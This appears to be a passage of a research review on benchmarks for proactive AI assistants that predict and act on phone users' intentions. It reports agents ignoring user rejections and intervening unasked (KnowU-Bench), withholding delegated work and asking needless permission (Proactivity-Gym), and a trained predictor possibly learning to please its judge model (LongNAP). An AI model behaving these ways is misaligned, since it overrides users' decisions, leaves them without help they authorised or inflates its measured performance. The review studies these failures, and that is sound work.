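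The trained model's precision of 71.2% would probably not hold over a working day. Half of the test moments are positive, but chatbot use makes up only a quarter of all recorded events. If only a quarter of the test moments were positive, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 45%. To stay at 71%, the model would need a false-alarm rate of about 12%. The false-alarm rate might be lower in daily use than in the test, because the researchers left out easy negatives, such as periods of inactivity, and chose negatives that resembled the moments when people sought help. But with people who use chatbots less than these students do, there would be fewer moments when an offer of help would be correct.

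### Predicting the next task

The participants in *FingerTip 20K* lived in mainland China and used their own Android phones for a month. When they had a real reason to use the phone, they could open an app, describe the intended task in a sentence and select the type of place they were in. They then carried out the task while the app recorded their screens and actions. They could submit up to 12 tasks a day.

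The model has to predict the written sentence from a short profile with details such as age and occupation, the exact time, the type of place and up to 20 recent tasks. In the main test it gets no screenshots, so it must guess before the user has opened anything. A model judge decides whether the guess and the sentence describe the same task.

| Predictor | Correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | 3.1% |
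| GPT-4.1 | 7.2% |
| Qwen-QVQ-Max | 12.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned on 16,000 tasks | 26.0% |
| People | 30.3% |

The people in the last row were 20 annotators who had not contributed any of the recordings. They scored 30.3%, while people scored 90.35 on PIRA-Bench, where the correct answers were what other observers had inferred. The comparison is imperfect because people in the PIRA-Bench test saw the screens, but it suggests that observers can agree with one another far more often than they can predict what a particular person will do.

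A user may also have several likely tasks at a given moment but do only one of them next. GPT-4.1's score rose from 7.2% to 11.1% when it could name several possibilities and got credit if any of its top three was right. The test includes no moments when the user wanted nothing, so it cannot measure how often these models would interrupt needlessly.

A separate test gives the agent the user's instruction and checks whether the agent carries out the task the way that user usually does. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model built for operating phones, completed 38.5% of these tasks, while the fine-tuned Qwen model completed 15.5%. But the Qwen model's actions were 1.42 times as similar to the user's own as to those of a different type of user. For UI-TARS the ratio was 1.06, so it barely adapted to the individual.

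Yan and colleagues study a continuous series of tasks. A phone maker collected the real data in March and April 2024. Participants switched on a recorder, which prompted them each time they changed apps to say what they were using the app for. Language models then generated another 59,362 intentions for real and fictional user profiles, and a GUI agent acted them out on emulated phones. These generated intentions make up 82% of the benchmark's 72,511, but all the test data is real.

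The benchmark tests the agent's three steps separately: understanding what the user has been doing, predicting the next intention and executing it. Understanding includes finding where one intention ends and the next begins. In the execution test, the agent is given the true intention. The table shows the results for Qwen-2.5-7B on understanding and prediction. Similarity measures how close the model's description is in meaning to the user's own, with 1 meaning identical.

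| Task | Measure | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Intentions separated correctly | 12.1% | 100% |
| Understanding | Similarity of description | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Prediction | Right category of intention | 43.5% | 50.0% |
| Prediction | Similarity of description | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Across four models, fine-tuning raised similarity by an average of 0.32 for understanding and 0.10 for prediction, so the models improved much more at recognising what a user had just done than at predicting what the user would do next. A similarity of 0.40 does not mean that 40% of the predictions were right. The researchers examined low-scoring descriptions in the understanding task and found that most were too general or left out details, such as the particular item the user wanted.

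In Yan and colleagues' experiment, four agents executed tasks more like the user when the researchers showed them how the user had carried out a similar task before. The share of steps that matched the user's own rose by an average of 6.9 percentage points. The paper's abstract wrongly credits this gain to fine-tuning.

When the researchers ran all three steps in sequence, the best system completed the user's next task 22.7% of the time. When they gave it the user's true intention instead of its own prediction, it succeeded 47.6% of the time. Wrong predictions therefore roughly halved its success rate, but it still failed more than half the time when given the true intention.

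The researchers also had a model rate its confidence in each prediction and discard the doubtful ones. The table converts their percentages into outcomes per 100 predictions.

| Minimum confidence | Suggestions made | Tasks completed | Tasks not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 23 | 77 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| 0.80 | 14 | 5 | 9 |

The strictest setting prevents 68 failures but also 18 successes. By Horvitz's rule, that is worthwhile if a failed suggestion harms the user more than about a quarter as much as a successful one helps. At that setting, the agent still fails almost twice for every task it completes.

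### Suggesting only routine tasks

An agent could limit itself to habits, which should be easier to predict. *PersonalAlign* tests this with a benchmark called AndroidIntent. The paper treats the first 80% of each FingerTip user's record as history and looks in the rest for tasks the user had often done before at similar times and in similar places. After annotators checked the candidates, 215 routines remained. The most common were sign-ins, followed by tasks such as setting alarms, checking the weather and tracking workouts. The benchmark also includes 100 moments that called for no suggestion.

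Four of the six models made suggestions almost regardless of the situation, with false alarms in 94% to 98% of the cases that called for no suggestion. GPT-5.1 had a false-alarm rate of 62% and made suggestions for 79% of the routines. GUI-Owl, which is designed to operate devices, had a lower false-alarm rate of 31% but missed 43% of the routines.

Precision obscures much of this problem because 68% of the test cases are positive, so a model that always made a suggestion would have a precision of 68%. GLM-4.5V had a precision of only 68.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 94%. As on ProactiveBench, recall does not measure the quality of the suggestions. UI-TARS-1.5 had a recall of 99%, but only 19% of its suggestions matched the user's intent, according to the model judge.

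The researchers' system, HIM-Agent, organises the history before passing it to the model. Each day, it groups records with similar wording and actions. It marks a group as a routine only if the task recurs often enough and at consistent times and places. GPT-5.1 then receives a typical example of the routine and its usual time and place, instead of a list of recent tasks.

This reduced GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate from 62% to 49% and raised the share of matching suggestions from 32% to 36%. Without the check for consistent times and places, the false-alarm rate rose to nearly 70%, so a system that has information about a user's habits can evidently still make suggestions at the wrong time.

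AndroidIntent also contains 775 vague instructions, from which the researchers removed a preference that the agent could work out from the user's history, such as which shopping app the person uses. GPT-5.1 got 26.4% of the steps right with the full instructions and 20.3% with the vague ones. HIM-Agent raised Qwen3-VL's score on the vague instructions from 20.6% to 24.0%, making up a little over half of the drop caused by the missing preferences.

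### Learning from a month of screenshots

Shaikh and colleagues try to predict everything a person does on a phone, without asking them to state any intention. They used screenshots from 20 people's phones, taken in March and April 2021 and covering 1,837 hours of screen time. A model turned the screenshots into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions. The system must predict the next eight actions, about two minutes of phone use, from the previous 16.

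Their system, LongNAP, works in two stages. It first writes down what the user seems to be doing and uses that text to search a memory of earlier observations and reasoning. It then revises its reasoning using what it finds and predicts the next actions. For example, when someone has just received critical reviews of a research paper, LongNAP might find in its memory that this person usually divides up such work with co-authors on Slack, and so predict that they will open Slack and message their co-authors.

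LongNAP learns from what the user does next. It makes several predictions, a model judge compares each with what the user did, and training reinforces the better ones. The reasoning behind the best prediction goes into the memory. This method needs no annotators, so in principle an agent could keep learning for as long as it watches the user.

The researchers trained a separate model for each person on two weeks of data and tested it on the fourth week. The judge scored similarity from 0 to 1.

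| Method | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, prompted | 0.18 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, prompted with similar past actions | 0.20 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned to imitate the records | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, prompted with similar past actions | 0.27 |
| LongNAP, built on Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | 0.38 |

A prediction that scores 0.5 has the main activity right but may get details or the order wrong. LongNAP reached this score in 17.1% of cases. To measure confidence, the researchers sampled 20 predictions for each moment and checked how similar they were. Where the predictions agreed most, 25.9% reached 0.5, so an agent that spoke only at those moments would still be wrong about three times out of four.

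The same judge model provided both the training rewards and the final scores, so LongNAP may have partly learned what that judge scores highly. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because two of the authors also compared predictions and preferred LongNAP's to those of the other methods in 79% of pairs. The records also contain errors. The researchers checked their description method on computer sessions by comparing its output with descriptions written by people. When the model had the screen images but no mouse or keyboard data, which the phone recordings also lack, its descriptions scored only 0.60.

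### How much history, profiles and training help

All these studies give models some information about the user, but the benefit varies widely. The table lists comparisons in which the researchers changed only one thing. Rows from different tests use different measures, so only the direction and rough size of the differences in results are comparable.

| What the researchers added | Test | Without | With |
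|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | *FingerTip 20K*, correct tasks | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Profile | Yan and colleagues, right category | 53.1% | 55.5% |
| Time | *FingerTip 20K*, correct tasks | 4.1% | 7.2% |
| Relevant past tasks | *FingerTip 20K*, with three screenshots | 4.3% | 13.8% |
| Statistics on past requests for help | *ProAgentBench*, when to help | 53.7% | 60.1% |
| Training on real examples | *ProAgentBench*, when to help | 57.3% | 74.0% |
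| Training on real examples | *FingerTip 20K*, correct tasks | 3.1% | 26.0% |

Profiles help least. For predicting what someone will do at noon, a record of their earlier lunch orders is much more useful than knowing that they are a 20-year-old student in Beijing. The form of the history matters too. In *ProAgentBench*, retrieving similar past events raised accuracy by only about one point, while summary statistics, such as how often people sought help in a given app, raised it by more than six.

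Training helps most, and more examples help further. In *FingerTip 20K*, 1,000 training tasks brought the small model to 11.8%, and 16,000 brought it to 26.0%. The exception is LongNAP's baseline, where training a model to imitate the records hardly improved on prompting, possibly because sequences of eight detailed actions vary too much to imitate. Rewarding predictions for their overall similarity to the records worked much better.

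Generated data can still be a useful supplement. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on different parts of their collection. When trained only on data based on fictional profiles, the model separated intentions well (95.7% correct) but wrote the worst descriptions (similarity of 0.35). Combining real and generated data gave the best results on both measures. The sets differed in size, so the experiment does not show how many generated examples are as useful as one real example.

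Much of the benefit depends on having observed the particular user:

- In *FingerTip 20K*, a fine-tuned model's score fell from 19.9% to 15.1% for people whose data it had not trained on.
- In Yan and colleagues' prediction task, fine-tuning improved Qwen-2.5-7B's choice of category by 6.5 points for familiar users but by only 1.6 points for new ones.
- LongNAP's lead over Gemini shrank from 39% to 13% when Shaikh and colleagues trained it on ten people and tested it on five others.

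A newly installed agent would therefore perform worse than the main results suggest. To improve, it would need to watch its user for weeks.

### What behaviour leaves out

A record of behaviour shows what someone did, which annotators can only guess, but it doesn't show whether they would have welcomed an offer of help. For example, if researchers score an agent's offer to book a restaurant against a recording of what a group of friends did without the offer, they can't tell whether the friends would have wanted it.

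| What happened without the agent | Score for the offer | Would the friends have welcomed it? |
|---|---|---|
| One of them booked a minute later | Right | Perhaps, but it saves little |
| They walked in, as planned | Wrong | No |
| They forgot, and the restaurant was full | Wrong | Yes |
| They had never learned that it fills up, and ate elsewhere | Wrong | Probably |

A behavioural test penalises the agent for the last two offers, although they are the most useful. Training on behaviour has the same bias. A model rewarded for predicting what people do will learn not to suggest bookings to people who tend to forget to make them.

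Testing predictions against what users did next can also make an agent look more useful than it is. Shaikh and colleagues' judge gives full marks to a correct prediction that someone will keep scrolling through videos, but that prediction gives an agent nothing to do. If someone snoozes an alarm every morning, the most accurate prediction is that they will snooze it again, although they might prefer help getting up. Even when the agent could do the task, the user may want to do it personally, as with choosing a present or replying to a friend.

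Turning to a chatbot is better evidence that a person wanted help, but it covers only some needs. *ProAgentBench* counts someone who searches the web, asks a colleague or struggles alone as having no need. The people it counts as needing help have already noticed their problem and know where to get help, so an agent that offers help before they ask saves them the effort of typing a question. The dataset also under-represents sensitive matters because filters and volunteers removed private screens.

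These errors can raise or lower the score, so the 12.8% that the best untrained model scored in *FingerTip 20K* is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of its suggestions people would accept. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether users would find their agent's suggestions useful, timely or intrusive. Researchers could learn more from the same recordings by showing participants the predictions that did not come true and asking which they would have wanted at the time.

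## Tests with simulated users

Recordings of users working without an agent cannot show whether they would accept, refuse or ignore an agent's suggestions. Nathani and colleagues therefore argue that researchers can evaluate a proactive agent faithfully only if a user interacts with it. Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a simulated user, which is a language model given a written goal or persona. This lets researchers restart the same situation many times and compare how different agents handle it.

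### A user who has to move through screens

PARE-Bench, which Nathani and colleagues published in April 2026, has 143 scenarios in nine everyday apps, such as e-mail, notes, shopping and apartment search. A coding agent wrote the scenarios, and the researchers checked each one. GPT-5-mini plays the user and can use only the functions on its current screen. To send an e-mail, the user has to start a draft, enter the recipient, write the text and press send. The assistant can call any function in any app directly. Because the user has to navigate, the assistant can observe steps such as opening a conversation and use them as evidence about the user's goal.

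Until the user accepts a proposal, though, the assistant can only observe and look things up. In Nathani and colleagues' opening example, a user has a half-finished shopping list when a flatmate writes that they are out of soap. Under PARE's rules, one cycle could run like this:

| Simulated user | Assistant |
|---|---|
| Gets a shortened notification of the flatmate's message | Gets the full text |
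| Opens the messaging app, then the conversation | Looks up the shopping list and finds no soap on it |
| Reads the message | Proposes adding soap to the list |
| Accepts | Adds the soap, reports that it is done and goes back to observing |

If the user rejects the proposal, the assistant returns to observing without changing the list. At the end, a program checks whether the list contains soap. Two measures summarise the outcome:

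acceptance rate = accepted proposals / all proposals

success rate = user goals met / all user goals

If the assistant had also offered to order soap online and the user had refused, the acceptance rate would be 50% and the success rate 100%.

Nathani and colleagues ran each scenario four times with each of seven models as the assistant. All figures are percentages. The last column shows how often the user responded to a proposal by looking at the relevant app instead of accepting or rejecting it right away.

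| Assistant | Success, average | Success in all four runs | Turns with a proposal | Acceptance | User looked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.1 | 16.1 | 19.1 | 67.1 | 18.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.0 | 18.2 | 12.8 | 78.2 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5 | 37.4 | 17.5 | 28.1 | 70.2 | 23.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.1 | 11.9 | 16.5 | 71.2 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 18.5 | 6.3 | 20.5 | 63.7 | 26.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0 | 1.4 | 23.0 | 58.4 | 29.1 |
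| Gemma 3 4B | 3.0 | 0.7 | 14.2 | 17.6 | 74.7 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash met the user's goal equally often, but Claude made a third fewer proposals. A test that counted only completed tasks would not have shown this difference. The user accepted 64% of the small Qwen model's proposals, but the model met the goal in fewer than one run in five. Nathani and colleagues conclude that small models are limited more by their ability to carry out tasks than by their ability to guess them. They suggest that a small model on the phone could observe the user and call a larger model only after the user accepts a proposal, but they have not tested this combination.

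The last column measures how the user responds to proposals, which a recording cannot show. The simulated user rejected only 8% of Claude's proposals outright, but it responded to another 18% by going to read the e-mail or message. Nathani and colleagues classify these proposals as premature, because the user had seen only a notification and could not yet judge the offer. The user might have accepted at once if the assistant had waited a turn or two. In most of these cases, the run reached its ten-turn limit while the user was still looking.

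That limit also affects the success rate, which counts what the user and the assistant achieve together. The simulated user takes one action per turn, so it can rarely finish a task alone in ten turns, as Gemma's 3% success rate suggests. The test therefore shows which assistants help such a user most, but not how much time they would save a person who could simply type "soap".

The acceptance rates look much better than the precision of models on recorded screens. One reason is that every scenario in PARE-Bench contains a task for the assistant, so the benchmark has no scenarios in which the assistant should do nothing. Irrelevant events also did less damage in PARE-Bench. When Nathani and colleagues added up to six spurious notifications a minute, the models made proposals about as often as before, and the user accepted about as many. In PIRA-Bench, irrelevant screens lowered precision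 by 31 to 42 points. A promotional e-mail that arrives as a separate piece of text is probably easier to dismiss than a series of screenshots from an unrelated app.

### Acting, asking or staying silent on a live phone

*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate an actual Android interface. The agent receives screenshots from an emulated phone with 23 apps and responds by tapping, swiping and typing. The benchmark has 42 tasks with clear instructions, 86 "personalised" tasks with vague ones, such as ordering lunch, and 64 proactive tasks with no instruction. In a proactive task, the agent gets the time, the place, the screen and a log of the user's past behaviour. It must then act, ask for consent or stay silent.

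The right response to a situation can depend on the user. Chen and colleagues wrote profiles for a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother, and they run each proactive situation with all four. When the user arrives at the office in the morning, for example, the agent might need to order coffee, ask first or do nothing, depending on that person's routine. GPT-4o plays the user based on the profile, which the agent never sees, and accepts or rejects whatever the agent asks about. The agent fails the task if it goes ahead after the user says no.

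The table combines the easy and hard tasks for five of the 11 models. All figures are percentages of tasks completed successfully.

| Model | Clear instructions | Vague instructions | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81 | 44 | 69 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 79 | 30 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79 | 28 | 44 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 48 | 14 | 63 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43 | 5 | 66 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the gap between following instructions and helping is even larger in proactive tasks than in personalised ones, but in their results it is smaller for all five of these models. The two Qwen models did better without an instruction than with a clear one.

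Qwen3.5-397B probably reached 63% overall because an agent can pass many proactive tasks by doing nothing. It stayed silent in 73.7% of the cases that called for silence and stopped after 75.0% of rejections, but it acted in only 31.8% of the cases that called for action. With those rates, it could reach 63% only if most of its tasks rewarded restraint. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted in 70.8% of the cases that called for action, the highest rate of any model. A single success rate can therefore make a passive agent look almost as good as a helpful one.

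Chen and colleagues also examined why Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 20 of the 64 proactive tasks. In 12 it intervened without good reason, and in four it stayed passive when it should have helped, for example by doing nothing at 8:10 in the morning, when the grandmother usually checks the weather in Beijing. Claude mishandled the interface in three tasks and ignored a rejection in one. These numbers are small, but as in the PIRA-Bench results, a strong model's main problem was deciding whether to help, and most of its wrong decisions were unnecessary interventions.

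The user's routine is easier to find in these logs than on a real phone, because a language model wrote the logs from the profiles and even the noisy version adds only about 25% irrelevant events. The agent also learns from its instructions when to choose between acting, asking and monitoring, whereas an agent that runs all day has to notice such moments itself, among thousands of others.

### Help that extends over a week

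A suggestion can have consequences days later. Proactivity-Gym, which Oh and colleagues introduced in September 2026, simulates these consequences in ten scenarios of seven to ten days each. Messages and files arrive as a simulated clock advances, and the agent's earlier actions determine which tasks come up later. Each scenario has three versions of the user. The Reviewer wants to approve changes, the Planner lets the agent prepare things, and the Operator delegates specified actions entirely.

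In one scenario, a user named Jordan asks on Monday whether a monitor really costs £150. A proactive agent should notice that Jordan's laptop also needs a £10 cable, prepare a plan for the whole £160 purchase and arrange to check the stock on Tuesday. On Tuesday, Jordan has 20 minutes for a phone session, but reviewing the purchase takes ten minutes and discussing a warranty takes 20. Orders close at noon, while Jordan can add the warranty within 30 days, so the agent should deal with the purchase and put off the warranty. If the order goes through, photos on Friday show that the wrong cable has arrived. On Sunday the monitor's price drops to £135, and the agent should prepare a claim for the £15 difference. An agent that never placed the order would instead offer the lower price.

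Oh and colleagues tested nine models in three harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and memory. This made 23 combinations, each with 90 runs. They measured three parts of their framework:

- **Task capability**, from 0 to 100, combines automatic checks with model judges' ratings of how well the agent found needs and did the work.
- **Timing** is the share of runs in which the agent both attended to the urgent task and explicitly put off the competing one.
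- **Depth agreement** is the share of tasks in which the agent went as far as this user wanted, and no further.

Model judges also rated how much the user would trust the agent, from 1 to 5. The table shows each model's results averaged across harnesses.

| Model | Task capability | Timing | Depth agreement | Judged trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.1 | 51.7% | 52.4% | 4.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.0 | 16.7% | 50.5% | 3.87 |
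| GPT 5.6 Sol | 53.7 | 17.8% | 51.4% | 3.97 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 45.6 | 10.8% | 46.8% | 3.62 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44.5 | 3.7% | 46.1% | 3.24 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 43.9 | 6.3% | 47.0% | 3.51 |

The three smaller open models did even worse on capability and timing. Averaged across harnesses, every model except Claude Opus 5 scored below 20% on timing, but the harness made a large difference. GPT 5.6 Sol scored 25.6% with OpenClaw and 10.0% with Codex, while Claude Opus 5 scored 62.2% with OpenClaw and 41.1% with Claude Code.

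An agent can choose the right task and still get a low timing score. Across all combinations, the agents attended to the urgent task in 44% of runs but explicitly put off the other in only 11%. An agent that helped Jordan with the purchase but never mentioned the warranty would get no credit. That silence is a fault if the agent has forgotten the warranty, but a person might not mind it if the agent brought the warranty up on Sunday. Each scenario also contains only one such decision, so the timing scores are based on ten situations.

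The depth results show a problem that the earlier benchmarks could not reveal. When the user had fully delegated a task, the agents ended without a valid attempt at it in 77% of cases, and even Claude Opus 5 did so in 46%. In KnowU-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly failed by intervening needlessly. The same agent could fail in both ways, offering help that nobody needs and asking for permission that it already has.

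Oh and colleagues switched reasoning off in the main runs and repeated the test with it on for only one combination, GPT 5.6 Sol with Codex. From no reasoning to the highest effort, task capability rose from 50.0 to 58.9. Timing rose from 10.0% to 17.2%, with no further benefit beyond medium effort. The agent's judgment of how far to go improved less, with depth agreement rising from 51.2% to 53.9%. It is unknown whether reasoning would help Claude Opus 5 more, so the main results may understate what the strongest agents can do in normal use.

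Across runs, task capability was only weakly correlated with timing (r = 0.31) and depth agreement (r = 0.34). *π-Bench* (2026) shows a similar separation for users who start with an incomplete request. Its simulated user has unstated requirements, such as a file format agreed in an earlier session. If the agent neither meets a requirement nor asks about it, the user eventually supplies it. Kimi K2.5 completed 61.6% of the checklist items for the finished work, but it met or asked about only 43.1% of the unstated requirements before the user supplied them.

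When the researchers removed the earlier related sessions, the share of requirements that agents handled unprompted fell by 9.5 points. The quality of the finished work fell by only 2.5 points, because the user made up for what the agents no longer knew. A measure of completed work may not show how much of the effort came from the user.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

All these results depend on a language model behaving like a person. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested this assumption on τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles airline and retail requests by chat. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users talking to the same agent. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave complete information at the start, showed little real uncertainty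 and adjusted without complaint when the agent made a mistake, whereas people pushed back. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with them than with people.

The best simulator scored 76.0 on a 0-to-100 scale of similarity to human users, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, so replacing GPT-4o or GPT-5-mini with a newer model may not improve the simulation.

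*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people on 18 of the retail tasks and found that the simulations overestimated the agent's success on some tasks and underestimated it on others. Where the agent succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded only 39% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with people 31% of the time. Chance may explain part of the second gap, because the researchers selected these tasks based on only five simulated runs each. The average gap in success rates between simulated users and people was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7 points).

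The customers in both studies had asked for something, so neither study shows how realistically a model can play a proactive agent's user, who has to judge offers they did not request. An overly cooperative simulated user would accept too many offers. Nathani and colleagues try to prevent this by instructing the simulated user to be "extremely strict", but the acceptance rate then depends on how the model playing the user interprets strictness. They tested this on 50 scenarios by changing that model. Each cell gives the acceptance rate followed by the success rate, in percent.

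| Assistant | User: GPT-5-mini | User: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | User: Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.8 / 45.5 | 49.5 / 26.0 | 80.0 / 36.5 |
| GPT-5 | 70.7 / 37.0 | 34.7 / 25.0 | 77.0 / 36.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0 / 35.0 | 32.9 / 26.0 | 74.6 / 44.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 61.6 / 20.0 | 23.9 / 13.5 | 76.4 / 11.5 |

Replacing GPT-5-mini with Claude as the simulated user lowered every assistant's acceptance rate by at least 30 points, more than the 18-point gap between the best and worst assistants with GPT-5-mini. An acceptance rate of 78% in PARE-Bench therefore does not predict how many offers people would accept.

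The ranking of the assistants depends partly on which model plays the user, although Nathani and colleagues write that it stays the same. Claude always had the highest acceptance rate, and the small Qwen model always had the lowest success rate. But Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest success rate of the three large assistants when GPT-5-mini played the user and the highest when Qwen did. The comparison between large and small models is therefore fairly reliable, but small differences among the large ones are not.

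The simulated users also lack some of the reactions that matter most for an always-on agent. PARE's user doesn't get tired, work on several things at once or differ from other users in how readily it trusts the assistant. Proactivity-Gym tracks the user's trust, but fixed rules determine every approval, and a language model only puts the decision into words. This keeps the model from granting permissions by accident and makes runs comparable, but the user never makes an exception to the written policy on a whim, as a person might.

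### Model judges rate trust too generously

In Proactivity-Gym, two other language models, Qwen 3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8-Flash, provide the trust ratings. They read the persona and the interaction history, then rate how understandable, competent and reliable the agent would seem to the user, and how much attachment to it and faith in it the user would have. Claude Opus 5 received 4.72 out of 5 for being understandable and 4.60 for competence, although it chose the wrong depth in almost half of its tasks.

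Across runs, judged trust correlated at 0.70 with task capability but only 0.23 with depth agreement. Some correlation with capability is expected, since competence is one of the five ratings. But the weak correlation with depth agreement is a serious problem for a measure of trust in proactive agents, because in Oh and colleagues' study with people, a single misjudged intervention sharply reduced trust even when the outcome was correct.

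The two judges' average trust ratings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.89. The ratings are therefore consistent, but both models could be similarly lenient about overstepping. Their verdicts on timing matched in 90% of cases, but mostly because both usually recorded a failure. Qwen judged 12.5% of the decisions fully correct and Gemini 7.9%. They still ranked the 23 combinations in nearly the same order, so the comparisons between agents are more reliable than the percentages.

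Depth agreement is the better measure, because the researchers specified the right depth for each task and persona in advance. Similarly, KnowU-Bench uses automatic checks wherever it can, such as whether an alarm is off or whether an agent continued after a rejection. Some tasks also use a model judge. For 26 of these, Chen and colleagues compared the combined scores from the checks and the judge with scores from four human experts. The combined scores were closer to the experts' than scores from automatic checks alone.

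### What carries over to agents that watch a screen

PARE and Proactivity-Gym give the agent text and direct access to app functions, so their success rates probably overstate what an agent could do with screenshots and taps. In ProactiveMobile, models found the right action with the right details far more often from text than from screenshots. An agent that watches the screen also has to find the soap message on the display before reasoning about it, and may never see a message that the user leaves unopened.

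Seeing only the screen could improve a GUI agent's timing. PARE's assistant often made offers too early because it had read an e-mail the user had not. An agent that sees only the screen learns what the e-mail says when the user opens it, so its offer is more likely to make sense to the user. But it can't make some useful early offers, such as a warning about a deadline in an unread message.

The failures of judgement are more likely to carry over to agents that work from a screen. The agents in Proactivity-Gym had the relevant messages, calendar entries and permissions as text, and they still failed to put off competing work or use the authority they had. Receiving the same information as images would not make those decisions easier. KnowU-Bench, whose agents used a live screen, supports this. Only three of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 20 proactive failures came from operating the interface, while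 16 came from helping when it should not have or failing to help when it should have.

None of these benchmarks measures how often an always-on agent would bother its user in a day. PARE-Bench reports proposals per turn, in scenarios that always contain a task. KnowU-Bench starts the agent at selected moments, and Proactivity-Gym compresses a week into 10 to 19 possible tasks. To estimate false alarms per hour, researchers would have to simulate long stretches in which the user needs nothing, and a user who becomes less patient after each useless offer.

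## Studies with people

Studies with people can show whether a suggestion would break someone's concentration or give them an idea they would not otherwise have had, which simulated users cannot reliably show. These studies use logs and tests to record what participants did, such as how many suggestions they opened or how many questions they answered correctly, and ratings and interviews to record what they thought of the assistant. So far, most of the results in favour of proactive help are ratings.

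### How GUMBO builds a model of its user

Of the assistants people tried in these studies, GUMBO comes closest to an agent that watches the whole screen. Shaikh and colleagues based it on a general user model (GUM), a growing collection of plain-language statements about the user, each with a confidence score. When a wedding invitation appears in a message, for example, the model might record that the user is invited to a friend's wedding, with a confidence of 1.0 because the invitation is on the screen. It might also record a latent goal, that the user needs to buy or rent a suit, with a confidence of 0.4 because nobody has mentioned one.

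The software takes a screenshot when the user types or clicks. A vision model transcribes the screen and describes the user's actions across up to ten images, and a privacy filter blocks material the user would probably not want stored. The language model Llama 3.3 70B then explains how the observation relates to the user, writes a statement, and rates its confidence in that statement from 1 to 10. The system rescales this rating to between 0 and 1. Llama also scores how quickly the statement will go out of date.

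The system then searches its collection for related statements. It ranks them by the words they share with the new one and reduces the relevance of older statements:

adjusted relevance = relevance × e^(−2 × d × age in days)

Here d is the score for going out of date. After one day, a statement with a d of 0.1 keeps 82% of its relevance, and one with a d of 0.9 keeps 17%. The search also favours variety, so that the results don't all repeat one fact. A language model labels each result as identical, similar or unrelated to the new statement, and a further step revises related statements together. Shaikh and colleagues illustrate this with the first author's habits:

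| Statement | Text | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Old | The user periodically looks at ice cream recipes while writing | 6 |
| New | The user sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting | 6 |
| Revised | Ice cream recipes regularly distract the user | 10 |

The language model sets the new score directly, without calculating the probability of each observation with and without the habit, as Bayes' rule would require. Two moderately confident statements therefore may not justify the maximum score. Contradictory evidence can also lower a score. A statement whose confidence falls to zero stays in the collection, where the user can see it, but searches skip it by default.

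### Which suggestions GUMBO shows

For each new statement, GUMBO retrieves related ones and writes five possible suggestions. It removes near-duplicates and estimates four quantities for each of the rest: the probability P that the user would find the suggestion valuable, the benefit B of completing it, the cost F of showing an unwanted suggestion and the cost M of withholding a wanted one. Following Horvitz's rule, it shows the suggestion if

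P > F / (B + F + M)

For example, if B is 5, F is 4 and M is 1, GUMBO shows any suggestion with a probability above 40%. A language model produces all four numbers, so the rule cannot correct estimates that are too favorable to its suggestions. Too many suggestions still passed this test, so Shaikh and colleagues added the limit of one a minute.

GUMBO also does as much of the work as it can without irreversible effects. For example, it might look for shops in Chicago that rent suits, but it would not place an order. It can search the web, run code and, with the user's permission, look through their files. The researchers switched off its ability to operate the computer during the study because they found that the models of early 2025 did this too slowly and unreliably. Their results therefore concern an assistant that watches the screen and prepares work, not one that operates people's apps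 unasked.

### How accurate and useful GUMBO was

Shaikh and colleagues first tested the user model on e-mail. Eighteen people each supplied their last 200 messages, judged ten statements from each of three versions of the system, and compared the versions.

| Version | Statements judged accurate | Brier score | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 76% | 0.17 | 62% |
| No retrieval | 73% | 0.36 | 46% |
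| No retrieval or revision | 74% | – | 42% |

The versions were about equally accurate, but people preferred the full system's statements. The Brier score measures calibration as the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct statement and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a system that always gave a confidence of 50% would score 0.25. The full system scored 0.17, much better than the 0.36 without retrieval but only slightly better than the 0.18 it would have scored by giving every statement a confidence of 76%. Its highest confidence scores were still informative, because participants judged every statement with a confidence of 10 to be accurate.

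Five people then ran GUMBO on their own computers for five days. It only observed on the first day and made suggestions on the other four. Participants judged 79% of a sample of its statements accurate, and its confidence in the statements had a Brier score of 0.28. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as calibrated, but a constant confidence of 50% would have scored better, at 0.25. Most of the error came from underconfidence, which they consider safer than overconfidence because the assistant then assumes less about the user.

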